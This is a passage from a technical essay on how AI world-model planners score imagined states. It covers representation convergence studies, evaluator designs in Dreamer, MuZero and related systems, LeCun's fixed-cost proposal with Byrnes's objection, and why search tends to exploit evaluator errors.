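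A different pair of observables can restore the guarantee. Two pictures from the side camera, taken a minute apart, both show the crack, so a latent state that explains why they agree must include it. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern, in which the part of a system's state that persists over a long interval while the rest gets scrambled is roughly a natural latent between the start and the end. This is a reason to train world models to predict over long intervals, using sensors that pick up what the evaluator cares about. Such training doesn't help with a brief pain that leaves no record, or with a painted wall that always produces the same reading as a real one.

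How many human concepts are natural latents is an open question. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the answer depends on the kind of concept. An advanced AI system that can already identify dogs or trees may never find a better way to do it than by the features people use. Concepts in physics are much less stable, and scientists have replaced them repeatedly. Others exist only because of a purpose, such as "pawn", which nobody would invent without chess. The essay has no experiments and doesn't classify moral or legal concepts, though "ownership" looks more like "pawn" than "dog".

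### Do separately trained networks converge?

Even without a guarantee, trained networks might end up with similar latent states. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that shared concepts are the usual outcome.

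Huh and colleagues encoded 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with a vision model and their captions with a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's space and calculated the fraction that appeared in both sets. This mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 by chance. The overlap was higher for stronger language models.

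Later researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the trend was a statistical artefact. Some similarity measures score unrelated networks higher when their codes are longer. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a good match.

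Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models by repeatedly shuffling the captions and recomputing the best match, then counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' full tables of similarities between items, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

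Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, still compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, but searched for them among far more items. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that both took images, or both took text, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. A car's nearest neighbour in a small collection may be any other car, but in a large one the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap was stable when the number of neighbours was set to one per cent of the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Among 55 language models they also tested, recent ones no longer followed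 the original trend on reasoning benchmarks, though the trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) suspected that Gröger and colleagues had mixed up two questions: whether models agree locally or globally, and whether they agree on relations or on distances. They measured global agreement on relations using the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items. Agreement on these links generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement dropped and the trend flattened.

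Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question parts of all these results. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the shared tree links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats a local one. They attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to the ten-neighbour comparison, which works at a finer scale as the collection grows, as Koepke and colleagues also point out. They also show that correcting a maximum over layers can destroy a trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

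There is therefore a good case that models agree on coarse neighbourhoods, but the case that they agree on distances is weak or unsettled. This matters for any planner that scores an imagined state by its distance from a goal, because two models can give every state the same neighbours and still differ on which of two distant states is closer to the goal.

### Joining world models

Most of these tests compare models of still images and text. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with the same six-layer design on different frozen image encoders and measured their overlap with a reference predictor built on DINOv2. Over ten rounds of training, the overlap rose in most tasks for SigLIP and MAE, which are transformers like DINOv2, but stayed low for ResNet, an older convolutional design. Longer training didn't raise the scores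 steadily.

They then tested whether the parts could work together. They froze the first three layers of one predictor and the last three of another, and trained small networks to connect them. The combined model had to plan by feeding its own predictions back in for five steps. The table shows the share of tasks it completed in two simulated environments.

| Predictor | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|
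| DINOv2 alone | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP alone | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE alone | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2, then SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP, then DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2, then MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| MAE, then DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE, then SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The maze results show that predictors with different encoders can exchange information that is useful for planning, but the Wall results are less encouraging. Li and colleagues suggest that the MAE predictor is the weaker planner in Wall and that a connecting network can't supply information the predictor lacks. That may be part of the reason, but the MAE predictor completed more than half the Wall tasks alone, so its early layers must carry much of the information needed for planning. Their summary measure also overstates how well the combinations perform, because it divides the combined success rate by the product of the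 two separate rates. By that measure, DINOv2 followed by SigLIP scores 0.80 in Wall, although its success rate of 0.62 is only 72% of SigLIP's own rate.

Like the linear map between car-racing agents that Ricciardi and colleagues used, these connections need data that show how the two codes correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between text embeddings, the vectors that represent the meaning of a passage, without such paired data. Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages. It maps both sets into a shared space and out again. Training pushes translated vectors to be indistinguishable from real ones, requires a vector translated there and back to return to where it started, and preserves the similarities between vectors.

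Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right passage. The closest candidate was right 99% of the time for translations from the model Granite to the model GTR, while untranslated vectors did no better than chance. Across the text models, the rate ranged from 82% to 100%. It was much lower for some translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, and was close to zero in four cases. The training is unstable, so the researchers picked the best of several runs. In one test, reducing the number of vectors from one model from 50,000 to 10,000 lowered the rate from 81% to 1%.

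If an evaluator could be connected to a planner in this way, it would need no labelled examples of the planner's states. But vec2vec, like de Blanc's map, uses only structure, so it too could confuse states with the same role in that structure, such as the real end of the corridor and the painted one.

### What similarity scores leave untested

A translation can score high on similarity and still be matched to the wrong vector, as happened with medical records in the same study. Jha and colleagues translated vectors from Granite to a third model, GTE. On passages like those in training, the average cosine similarity between the translation and the correct vector was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction, and the closest candidate was the correct one 95% of the time. On patient records the similarity was 0.85, but the closest candidate was correct only 8% of the time. Patient records resemble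 one another, so a translation can be close to the correct vector and even closer to many wrong ones. An evaluator that must distinguish a safe outcome from a very similar harmful one faces the same difficulty.

Averages also hide rare cases. In a test with 1,024 items, each item's own neighbours contribute about a thousandth of the overlap score, so two models could place a single cracked cup quite differently with almost no effect on the score. If neither model encodes the crack, they can still agree perfectly.

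Low similarity doesn't prove that translation will fail, either. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behave alike although their internal states don't align, and a suitable τ might still exist for such a pair.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises a philosophical objection, arguing that convergence doesn't settle what a representation is about. It cites the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying whether a state that responds to two different things stands for one of them or for either. Two world models might match because both have a state that is active at the real end of the corridor and at the painted one, but a goal attached to that state would still reward the painted end. The article suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks. Li and colleagues' planning test partly does this, but it joined two predictors and didn't test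 whether an evaluator trained on one model's states could correctly score the other's.

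## How do current agents score the states they imagine?

Separately trained networks may not end up with compatible codes, so most engineers give the evaluator the planner's latent states as input from the start of its training. The designs differ in whether reward also shapes those states. During training, software calculates how a small change to each weight in a network would alter the error, a list of effects called the gradient, and uses it to adjust the weights and reduce the error. The latent states adapt to the evaluator if the gradient of the reward error passes through it into the encoder and predictor. Otherwise, only the evaluator adapts.

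### Dreamer's reward head and critic

Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer in 2019 and have released several versions since. Its latent state has two parts, a memory of what has happened so far and a sampled part that describes the present. Dreamer uses the memory and the new image to produce the sampled part when it encodes a state, but only the memory when it imagines one. Training penalises differences between the encoded and imagined versions of the sampled part, which keeps imagined states similar to encoded ones.

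Small networks called heads take the latent state as input. One head reconstructs the image, and another, the reward head, predicts the reward. Both learn from recorded experience, and their errors send gradients back into the encoder and the memory. Hafner and colleagues tested how much each signal contributes in their 2020 version for Atari games. Performance fell severely when they blocked the gradient from the images, but not when they blocked the gradient from the reward, which even helped in some games. They suggested that a representation not specifically trained to predict past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

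The critic learns inside the world model. Starting from an encoded state, an actor (a network that picks actions) and the predictor produce a sequence of imagined states, and the reward head scores each step. The critic then learns to predict a target called the λ-return. Writing r̂ₜ for the predicted reward, V for the critic and γ for the discount factor, the target is:

Gₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(ẑₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

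At the last imagined state, the target G equals the critic's estimate V. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the imagined rewards rather than on the critic's estimate of the next state.

Suppose the kitchen robot imagines three pushes, and only the third earns a reward, 1 for a cup in the sink. The critic gives 0.5 to the state after one push, 0.6 after two and 0 after three, because nothing remains to be earned. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, we work backwards:

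- G₃ = 0
- G₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) = 1
- G₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.72
- G₀ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72) = 0.549

With λ = 0 the target for the starting state would be 0.45, which comes entirely from the critic's estimate after one push. With λ = 1 it would be 0.81, the discounted reward. Dreamer normally uses λ = 0.95, which gives about 0.78.

Suppose the cup actually lands beside the sink, but the reward head wrongly predicts 1 for the third push. G₀ then includes this error multiplied by (γλ)², which is 0.73 at Dreamer's setting. Nothing in the imagined sequence can reveal the mistake, so the critic learns it too.

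Sommer and Schilling point out that Dreamer does not plan through its model when it acts. Its actor has already learned from imagined sequences which actions score well. Training the actor therefore replaces the planner's search, and it exploits the evaluator's errors as search does. In the Atari version, gradients from the actor and critic do not reach the world model, so the model's code for states adapts to the reward head but not to the critic.

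### MuZero and TD-MPC2

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019, does not reconstruct images. One function encodes the observation as a latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. A third takes a latent state and outputs that state's value and a probability for each possible action. MuZero chooses its moves with a tree search, which uses the predicted rewards and values to decide which sequence of actions to extend next.

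In training, MuZero encodes a recorded position and runs the model forward five steps with the actions the agent actually took. At every step it compares the predicted reward, value and action probabilities with targets from the recorded game and the earlier searches. Gradients from all these errors update all three functions. No error term compares the latent state with the next observation or with that observation's encoding. The latent state therefore needs to carry only what helps predict rewards, values and the search's choices. With such states, MuZero matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at Go, chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero's search had the rules of each game.

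TD-MPC2 lies between the two. It has no decoder, but it is trained to make each predicted latent state match the encoding of the real next observation. That encoding is held fixed when the gradient is computed, so the prediction moves towards the encoding, not the reverse. The rest of the objective consists of reward and value errors, whose gradients reach the encoder and the predictor.

MuZero and TD-MPC2 also train their evaluators on the kind of state they will later score. In both, only the first state in a training sequence comes from an observation. The predictor produces the rest, and the reward and value heads are trained to predict correctly from them. Dreamer's reward head is trained on encoded states but later scores imagined ones, so it depends on the penalty that keeps the two kinds of state similar.

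### Models that only need the right values

Christopher Grimm and colleagues stated the principle behind designs like MuZero in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Take a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that assigns a value to every state. From a state s, one step under π has the expected worth

E[r + γv(s′)]

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the correct number for every state, every policy in the first set and every function in the second. It may be wrong about everything else.

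The cracked cups from the previous section show why the choice of the second set matters. One cup in ten has a crack, and the planner's code records only position. The next push will put the cup in the sink. Let v₁ be 1 for any cup in the sink, and let v₂ be 1 only for a whole cup in the sink. If we leave out reward and discount, the model predicts 1 under v₁, which is correct for every cup. Under v₂, the best it can do is predict 0.9 for every cup, though the correct value is 1 for a whole cup and 0 for a cracked one. The model is therefore value equivalent if the set contains only v₁, but not if it also contains v₂.

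Adding policies or functions can only reduce the number of models that qualify. Grimm and colleagues show that if the sets contain every policy and every function, only a correct model of the environment remains. Engineers with limited computing power have good reason to keep the sets small, since the model can then use its capacity for what matters to the task. But if someone later builds an evaluator for a different goal, that evaluator is in effect a new function v, and the principle doesn't guarantee that the model will be accurate for it.

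### What joint training covers

Joint training makes the planner and the evaluator use the same code, so nobody needs to write a translation map between them. If the encoder's weights drift so that the stored cup position rotates by a quarter turn, the reward head starts to make errors, and the next updates correct the head, the encoder or both. Training would therefore remove the mismatch that reversed the cup scores in the first section.

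The agreement holds for the signals in the training data. If no recorded reward ever depended on a crack, minimizing the reward error doesn't train the code to keep cracks. Dreamer's code may keep them anyway because its decoder has to reproduce the picture, but a thin dark line adds very little to the reconstruction error. MuZero isn't trained on reconstruction error. Even if the code keeps the crack, the reward head has learned to ignore it.

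It also holds only for situations like those in the data. A reward head trained on cups on a counter will still output a number for an imagined cup in mid-air, but no training example constrains that number. Agents that keep collecting experience can partly correct such errors. If an inaccurate score makes a plan look attractive, the agent carries it out and receives the real reward, and the next round of training corrects the score. Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2 normally learn this way. However, the agent has to make the mistake at least once, which is acceptable in a video game but may not be with a physical robot.

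### Critics on a frozen world model

Many engineers now train one world model without rewards, freeze it, and add an evaluator for each task. Gradients from the reward then update only the evaluator, which can learn to use the model's state representation but can't add information to it.

The simplest evaluator of this kind is LeWorldModel's distance to an encoded goal picture, which needs no training. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025, plans robot-arm movements using a similar distance. The goal and the imagined state share a code because the same encoder family produces both. The problem is the distance formula. Sommer and Schilling show that good prediction does not determine distances. They also prove that no symmetric distance can represent travel time exactly when some changes are hard to undo. For example, one push can take a cup from the edge of the counter to the floor, and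 no number of pushes brings it back, but the distance between the two latent states is the same in both directions.

They therefore trained a critic to estimate the number of steps between a latent state and an encoded goal. It learned from recorded trajectories by treating states an agent reached as if they had been its goals. The table gives success rates in per cent on LeWorldModel for two tasks, one in which a robot arm moves a cube and one in which a two-jointed arm must reach a set position. The first two columns use the cross-entropy method (CEM), a standard form of the sampling search described in the first section. The last column uses RP1, a planner that Sommer and Schilling trained to improve plans using the critic's scores.

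| Task | CEM, latent distance | CEM, critic | RP1, critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0 | 80.0 | 92.7 |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0 | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| Arm, loose tolerance | 98.7 | 88.0 | 100.0 |
| Arm, tight tolerance | 80.3 | 63.3 | 95.3 |

The cube results understate the critic's benefit. Because of how the benchmark counts success, an arm that does nothing already succeeds in 45.3% of the trials with distant goals. CEM achieves 23.2% of the remaining possible improvement when it scores states by distance, and 59.2% when it uses the critic instead.

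On the two-jointed arm, the critic made CEM worse, although RP1 did very well with the same critic. The size of the search can't fully explain this. CEM tries 9,000 imagined sequences per decision and RP1 tries nine, so CEM may be more likely to find a sequence the critic scores too highly. But a third search, which also tries 9,000, hardly changed when the critic replaced distance, going from 90.0% to 89.0% at the loose tolerance and from 69.3% to 70.3% at the tight one. A critic's quality evidently depends on the planner that uses it, so testing it with one planner doesn't show how well it will work with another.

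### Success classifiers

Engineers can also give a frozen world model an evaluator that recognises success. In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) trained a Dreamer-style world model on six hours of recordings in which people steered a simulated robot arm around a table without a set task. They froze the model and collected 50 demonstrations for each of eight skills, such as opening a drawer or switching on a light. For each skill, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the latent states of successful frames from those of other frames. The classifier takes 2,048 numbers as input and outputs a probability of success, which serves as the reward for imagined states. They then took a separate network that generates the robot's actions, already trained to imitate the demonstrations, and trained it entirely inside the world model to increase this reward.

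On held-out recordings, the classifiers had an average precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.98. Precision is the share of frames labelled as successes that were successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the classifier detected. An image classifier trained on the same demonstrations had the same recall but a precision of only 0.41, so more than half the successes it reported were false. False successes do more harm than missed ones in an evaluator, because a planner searches for high scores and will repeatedly return to a false one.

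Chandra and colleagues credit the structure of the latent space, which includes a memory of earlier frames. But the encoder had also already learned from about 500,000 recorded steps, while the image classifier had only the demonstrations, and the comparison can't separate these two advantages. Both figures are also for encoded states, so the evidence for imagined states is indirect. After practice in imagination, the average success rate over the eight skills in the simulator rose from about 55% to 84%. The researchers also had to penalise departures from the original behaviour, because a policy can learn to exploit errors in the world model.

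They also compared the classifier with an explicit translation map. In one variant, the world model learned from the simulator's exact object positions as well as from images. A decoder turned each imagined state back into those positions, and a hand-written rule computed the reward from them. This method, which is the scheme R(τ(z)) from the first section, often worked better than a classifier on the same world model. However, it needs exact object positions during training, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

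Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) reused the classifiers without retraining them in *Dream to Remember*. Their frozen policy turns random noise into actions, and a small steering network learns which noise to feed it. They write the critic's target differently from Dreamer, but it equals the λ-return. The software ends an imagined sequence once the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90%, which stops the steering network from collecting reward after the task is done. When the steering network learned the eight tasks one after another, entirely in imagination, average success rose from 63.7% to 74.8%.

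Tharwat and colleagues also tried the classifier as the evaluator in a direct search, which sampled actions from the frozen policy, used the world model to predict their results, and carried out one of the best-scoring candidates. Average success was 65.1%, barely above the policy's own 63.7%, while steering networks trained separately for each task reached 79.8%. The researchers explain that the search can only choose among actions the policy already proposes, so even a good evaluator can't help when none of those actions is good.

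For a second set of tasks, Tharwat and colleagues used a world model that had not been trained on those tasks, and they trained no classifier on it. To check the model, they had it replay real demonstrations in imagination, then trained one policy on the replays and another on the originals. The policy trained on the replays succeeded in 19.6% of trials, compared with 74.9% for the policy trained on the originals. In this setting, they took rewards from the environment and used the world model only to refresh the steering network's training on older tasks.

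### Rewards learned from an expert's behaviour

Sometimes nobody can label success, but there are recordings of an expert. For this case, *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) builds a reward from how closely the agent's latent states and actions resemble the expert's. A predictor learns to match the outputs of several networks with fixed random weights on the expert's data. Its error is small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones, so it measures how unlike the expert's a latent state and action are. A second predictor does the same for the agent's own past behaviour.

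Up to a scaling factor, the reward is 0.2 times the mismatch with the agent's own past minus 0.8 times the mismatch with the expert. An imagined step with an expert mismatch of 0.1 and an own-past mismatch of 0.5 gets −0.08 + 0.10 = 0.02. A familiar habit that the expert never showed, with mismatches of 1.0 and 0.1, gets −0.80 + 0.02 = −0.78. The own-past term encourages exploration early in training, when everything the agent does is far from the expert's behaviour.

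Li and colleagues compared this reward on latent states with the same reward on raw observations, which here are lists of measurements such as joint angles. The reward on raw observations did slightly worse on tasks with few measurements and failed completely on tasks with many. They think latent states work better because the latent space also has to support prediction, so it reflects how the body moves. Shorter inputs don't explain the difference, since the latent state has 512 numbers and the largest observation in their locomotion tasks has only 223. Unlike Chandra and colleagues, they trained the world model together with the reward, so latent states have now shown an advantage both when the latent space is frozen and when it changes during training. The reward measures resemblance to the expert's states, which doesn't establish that it captures what the expert was trying to do. An imagined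 state can resemble the expert's in every recorded respect and still have a different outcome.

### LeCun's fixed cost and Byrnes's objection

Except for the plain distance to a goal, all these evaluators learn at least part of what counts as good. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposed a stricter division between a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic, the design mentioned in the first section. A memory stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed, and the critic learns to predict the later cost from the earlier state. The world model learns separately, by predicting what happens next. To plan, the agent imagines the results of its actions and adjusts the actions to lower the sum of the intrinsic cost and the critic's predicted cost.

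LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed so that the agent can't drift away from its basic drives by learning. His examples include a full energy supply, standing upright for a robot with legs, and perceiving joy in nearby humans. A battery gauge is enough to measure the energy supply, and engineers know before training which wire carries its signal, but no wire carries a signal for a nearby human's joy.

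Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain produces motivation, made this his central objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). The cost function must exist before the agent learns, but the agent's concept of a joyful person exists only afterwards, as a pattern in its learned representation. Nobody knows how to write a fixed formula that refers to that pattern. The critic can't solve this, because it only learns to predict the output of the fixed cost function. This is the ontology identification problem again, with the hard-wired cost in place of the diamond goal.

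In talks since 2023, LeCun has called his approach objective-driven AI and described fixed "guardrail" objectives that the agent must satisfy alongside its task. A guardrail against hurting people still has to identify people and injuries in the world model's learned representation, so Byrnes's question also applies to it.

Researchers have since built systems that deal with narrower versions of the problem. LeCun co-authored LeWorldModel and two earlier world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. Sommer and Schilling say that all three usually score a state by its distance to an encoded goal. The distance formula is fixed in advance, but the learned encoder processes the goal picture, so a person can refer to a learned state by showing an example of it. This works for "the cube is here", but a photograph of a smiling person specifies joy much less well, because the nearest imagined state might be any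 scene with a similar face.

A frozen success classifier comes closer to LeCun's intrinsic cost, because it scores learned states and stays the same while the agent improves. But its builders need labelled examples and can train it only after the world model exists. Fifty demonstrations were enough to train a classifier to recognize an open drawer, where anyone can tell which frames show success. Nobody has shown that the same method works for a concept like joy, where the labels come from outward signs.

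## Why can a good score on recorded states mislead the planner?

Engineers usually test an evaluator on recorded states, as Chandra and colleagues did with their success classifiers. But a planner uses the evaluator on imagined states, and its search keeps the ones that score best, so an evaluator can do well in the test and still mislead the planner. Singh's two-room experiment is a useful case because it changed only the score and kept the same encoder, predictor and search.

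### A distance that stops growing

The original score was the squared latent distance to the goal picture. With this score, the agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

The predictor was good enough for planning, at least for recorded actions. Its errors build up as it works from its own outputs, but when Singh ran it for 75 steps under recorded actions, its final error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The planner never looks more than 25 steps ahead.

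Singh then encoded pictures of recorded positions and compared the latent distances with the true distances, in units of the simulated arena.

| True distance | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.03 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
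| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

Although the overall correlation is 0.43, the score works at short range and hardly works beyond it. Beyond 120 units, the average distance between codes falls by less than 4%, but that is enough to make the codes for positions 150 to 300 units apart slightly closer, on average, than those for positions 60 to 80 units apart. The agent's failures fit this pattern. In 26 of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, it finished further from the goal than it had started.

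A probe could still read the position from these latent states, and changing the score was enough to fix the planning. The agent reached 88% of the distant goals when the planner used decoded position, and 98% when it used a learned cost, which estimates the number of steps between two states. Singh trained the small network that computes this cost on pairs of frames from the same recorded episode, so the training needed no position labels. Even with only a third of the usual number of steps, the agent reached 92% of the distant goals using the learned cost, compared with 20% using latent distance.

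### Where the learned cost lost

Singh repeated the experiment on the weights that Maes and colleagues released for LeWorldModel. Latent distance was just as flat there, and the agent reached 14% of the distant goals. This time the simpler repair, decoded position, raised success to 70%, while the learned cost raised it only to 34%.

Singh's explanation is that the learned cost was trained only on encoded states, while the planner gives it one imagined state and one encoded goal. In the reproduction, the predictor was accurate enough for this mismatch not to matter. The network's average error rose from 12.5 frames on encoded pairs to 12.9 when one state was imagined. With the released weights, it rose from 10.4 to 18.0. A linear map gets worse gradually as imagined states drift away from encoded ones, while a more flexible network can make very large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

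This explanation is incomplete. Singh's abstract attributes the 34% to a network fitted to encoded frames, but in the detailed results the 34% comes from a second version, which Singh had also trained on imagined states. Its error with an imagined state was 8.2 frames, lower than the 12.9 of the network that reached 98% on the other weights. The drifting predictor can't be the whole reason either, because decoded position reached 70% with the same predictor.

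A likely reason is that Singh used recorded actions to produce the imagined training states. The planner's search scores 300 action sequences, shifts towards the best ones and repeats this 30 times, so it can reach imagined states that no recorded action leads to. Nobody measured the network's error on those states, so this explanation remains a guess.

The study is also limited because one independent researcher ran it in one simple environment, with one random seed for each trained model. Singh compared four trained models and found that success on distant goals followed the quality of the latent distance exactly. Singh also claims that success ran opposite to prediction accuracy, but the published one-step errors, given for three of the models, don't support this. The models with errors of 0.829, 0.116 and 0.410 had success rates of 80%, 26% and 14%, so the most accurate of the three was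 not the least successful. The models also differed in several training settings, so the comparison can't show what made the distances good or bad.

### Missing, misread or out of range

The two-room results help separate three failures that look alike from outside. First, the latent state can lack information that the goal depends on, as with the cracked cup whose code recorded only position. A probe then fails on encoded states, and only changing the encoder or its inputs can help. Second, the latent state can contain the information while the evaluator uses it incorrectly. In that case the score fails even though a probe succeeds, and a new score is enough to fix the problem, as in Singh's reproduction.

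The remaining failure appears only during search. The evaluator scores recorded states correctly, but the search finds imagined states that are unlike anything in the training data and that the evaluator scores too high. Neither a probe nor a test on held-out recordings will detect this, because neither uses the states that the search finds.

Search also favours errors for a purely statistical reason. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the evaluator's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the highest score will have an error of about +1.5 points on average. With 100 plans this rises to 2.5, and with 1,000 to 3.2, even though the plans are no better. Real errors are often larger in unfamiliar states, which makes plans that reach those states more likely to win.

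### One predictor and three sources of plans

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the source of the plans matters. Its main task is to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze to a place shown in a picture. It starts from H-JEPA, a planner with three predictors for different time scales. The upper two choose subgoals and the lowest chooses movements. H-JEPA begins with random plans and adjusts them up to 90 times, each time in the direction that lowers the predicted latent distance to the goal.

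The researchers stopped this search at several stages and ran the plans in the simulator from 720 saved situations. The real distance to the subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 adjustments. It was 22.8 after 30 adjustments and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the real and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

For each of 300 saved situations, they then collected eight plans from three sources: the search, recordings that began in a similar state, and a network trained on recordings to propose plans for a given goal. The same frozen predictor ranked each group. Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time.

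| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | Best plan picked | Real distance after the picked plan | Average gap, real minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Rank correlation may have dropped partly because the best plans from eight searches were closer in real quality than the eight recorded plans, which would make them harder to rank. But this can't explain why the predictions for the search's plans were too favourable by 17.4, about nine times the figure for recorded plans. The plan picked from the searches still ended closer to the subgoal than the picked recording did, because nobody had chosen the recordings for that subgoal.

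Liu and colleagues explain the difference by writing the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus an error. If the error is the same for every plan, the ranking stays correct. But a search that follows the slope of the predicted cost also follows the slope of the error, so it can lower the predicted cost by increasing the error, without lowering the true cost. They scored real and imagined results with the same distance formula, so the error came from imagining the wrong states, not from scoring correct ones wrongly.

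The paper's own planner, CriticJEPA, uses the proposal network to generate plans and the predictor mainly to choose among them. Across three trained models, H-JEPA solved 67.6% of the standard maze tasks, a single proposal solved 44.7%, and choosing among many proposals solved 78.7%. Adding five small adjustments, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised this to 89.1% and used about a twenty-sixth of H-JEPA's computation. More adjustments didn't help further. On one model, success fell from 94.7% with two adjustments to 90.7% with twenty.

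*DREAMSTEER* (2026) relies on the same division of labour. Its world model has to rank a robot policy's candidate actions correctly, but it doesn't have to predict their exact rewards. However, the approach depends on good proposals. On a block-pushing task with three levels of planning, CriticJEPA succeeded in only 22.7% of trials, compared with 9.3% for H-JEPA. Liu and colleagues also ran the ranking experiment on only one model in one maze, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

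### What average error leaves out

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a limit on how far an agent's predicted total reward can be from the real total. Let ε_rew be the largest error of the reward model on any state and action, and ε_dyn the largest one-step error of the predictor. The gap is then at most

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + K · ε_dyn, where K = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

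The constants L_f, L_r and L_π measure how sharply the next state, the reward and the chosen action can change when their inputs change slightly. The result requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1. For example, if γ = 0.9, L_f = L_r = 1 and L_π = 0 (the agent always takes the same action), a reward error of 0.01 can shift the total by up to 0.1, and a prediction error of 0.01 by up to 0.9.

Both errors in the formula are the largest that occur anywhere, so a low average error on recorded states doesn't limit them. If the reward model is off by at most 0.01 on every recorded state but by 1 on some imagined state, the first term allows an error of 10. The formula held in all 525 cases that Timor and colleagues tried, but its limit was typically about 65 times the real gap, so it is better for seeing which errors matter than for predicting their size.

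Longer plans make prediction errors worse. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a reward model's error can grow in proportion to the number of steps, while a small prediction error at each step can add an error that grows with the square of that number. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose among a large set of policies. Under a weaker definition, it derives a planning horizon within which an agent can stay safe.

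Several predictors trained on the same data tend to disagree about unfamiliar states, which seems to offer a warning sign, but Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this sign can disappear in Dreamer's type of world model. They trained agents on four simulated movement tasks, used the model to imagine 50 steps from each of many starting states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the rewards. Reward predictions were accurate when each step started from a state that a new observation had just corrected, but systematically too high when the model worked only from its own outputs.

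Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined sequences drift back towards familiar parts of the latent space. For a trained agent, these are mostly states in which it is doing well, so the reward head scores them highly. The five predictors used for comparison also give similar outputs there, even as the imagined body positions move further from the real ones. The evaluator then scores a familiar kind of state instead of the one the actions would produce. The researchers present the evidence for this drift as an observation, not a proven mechanism.

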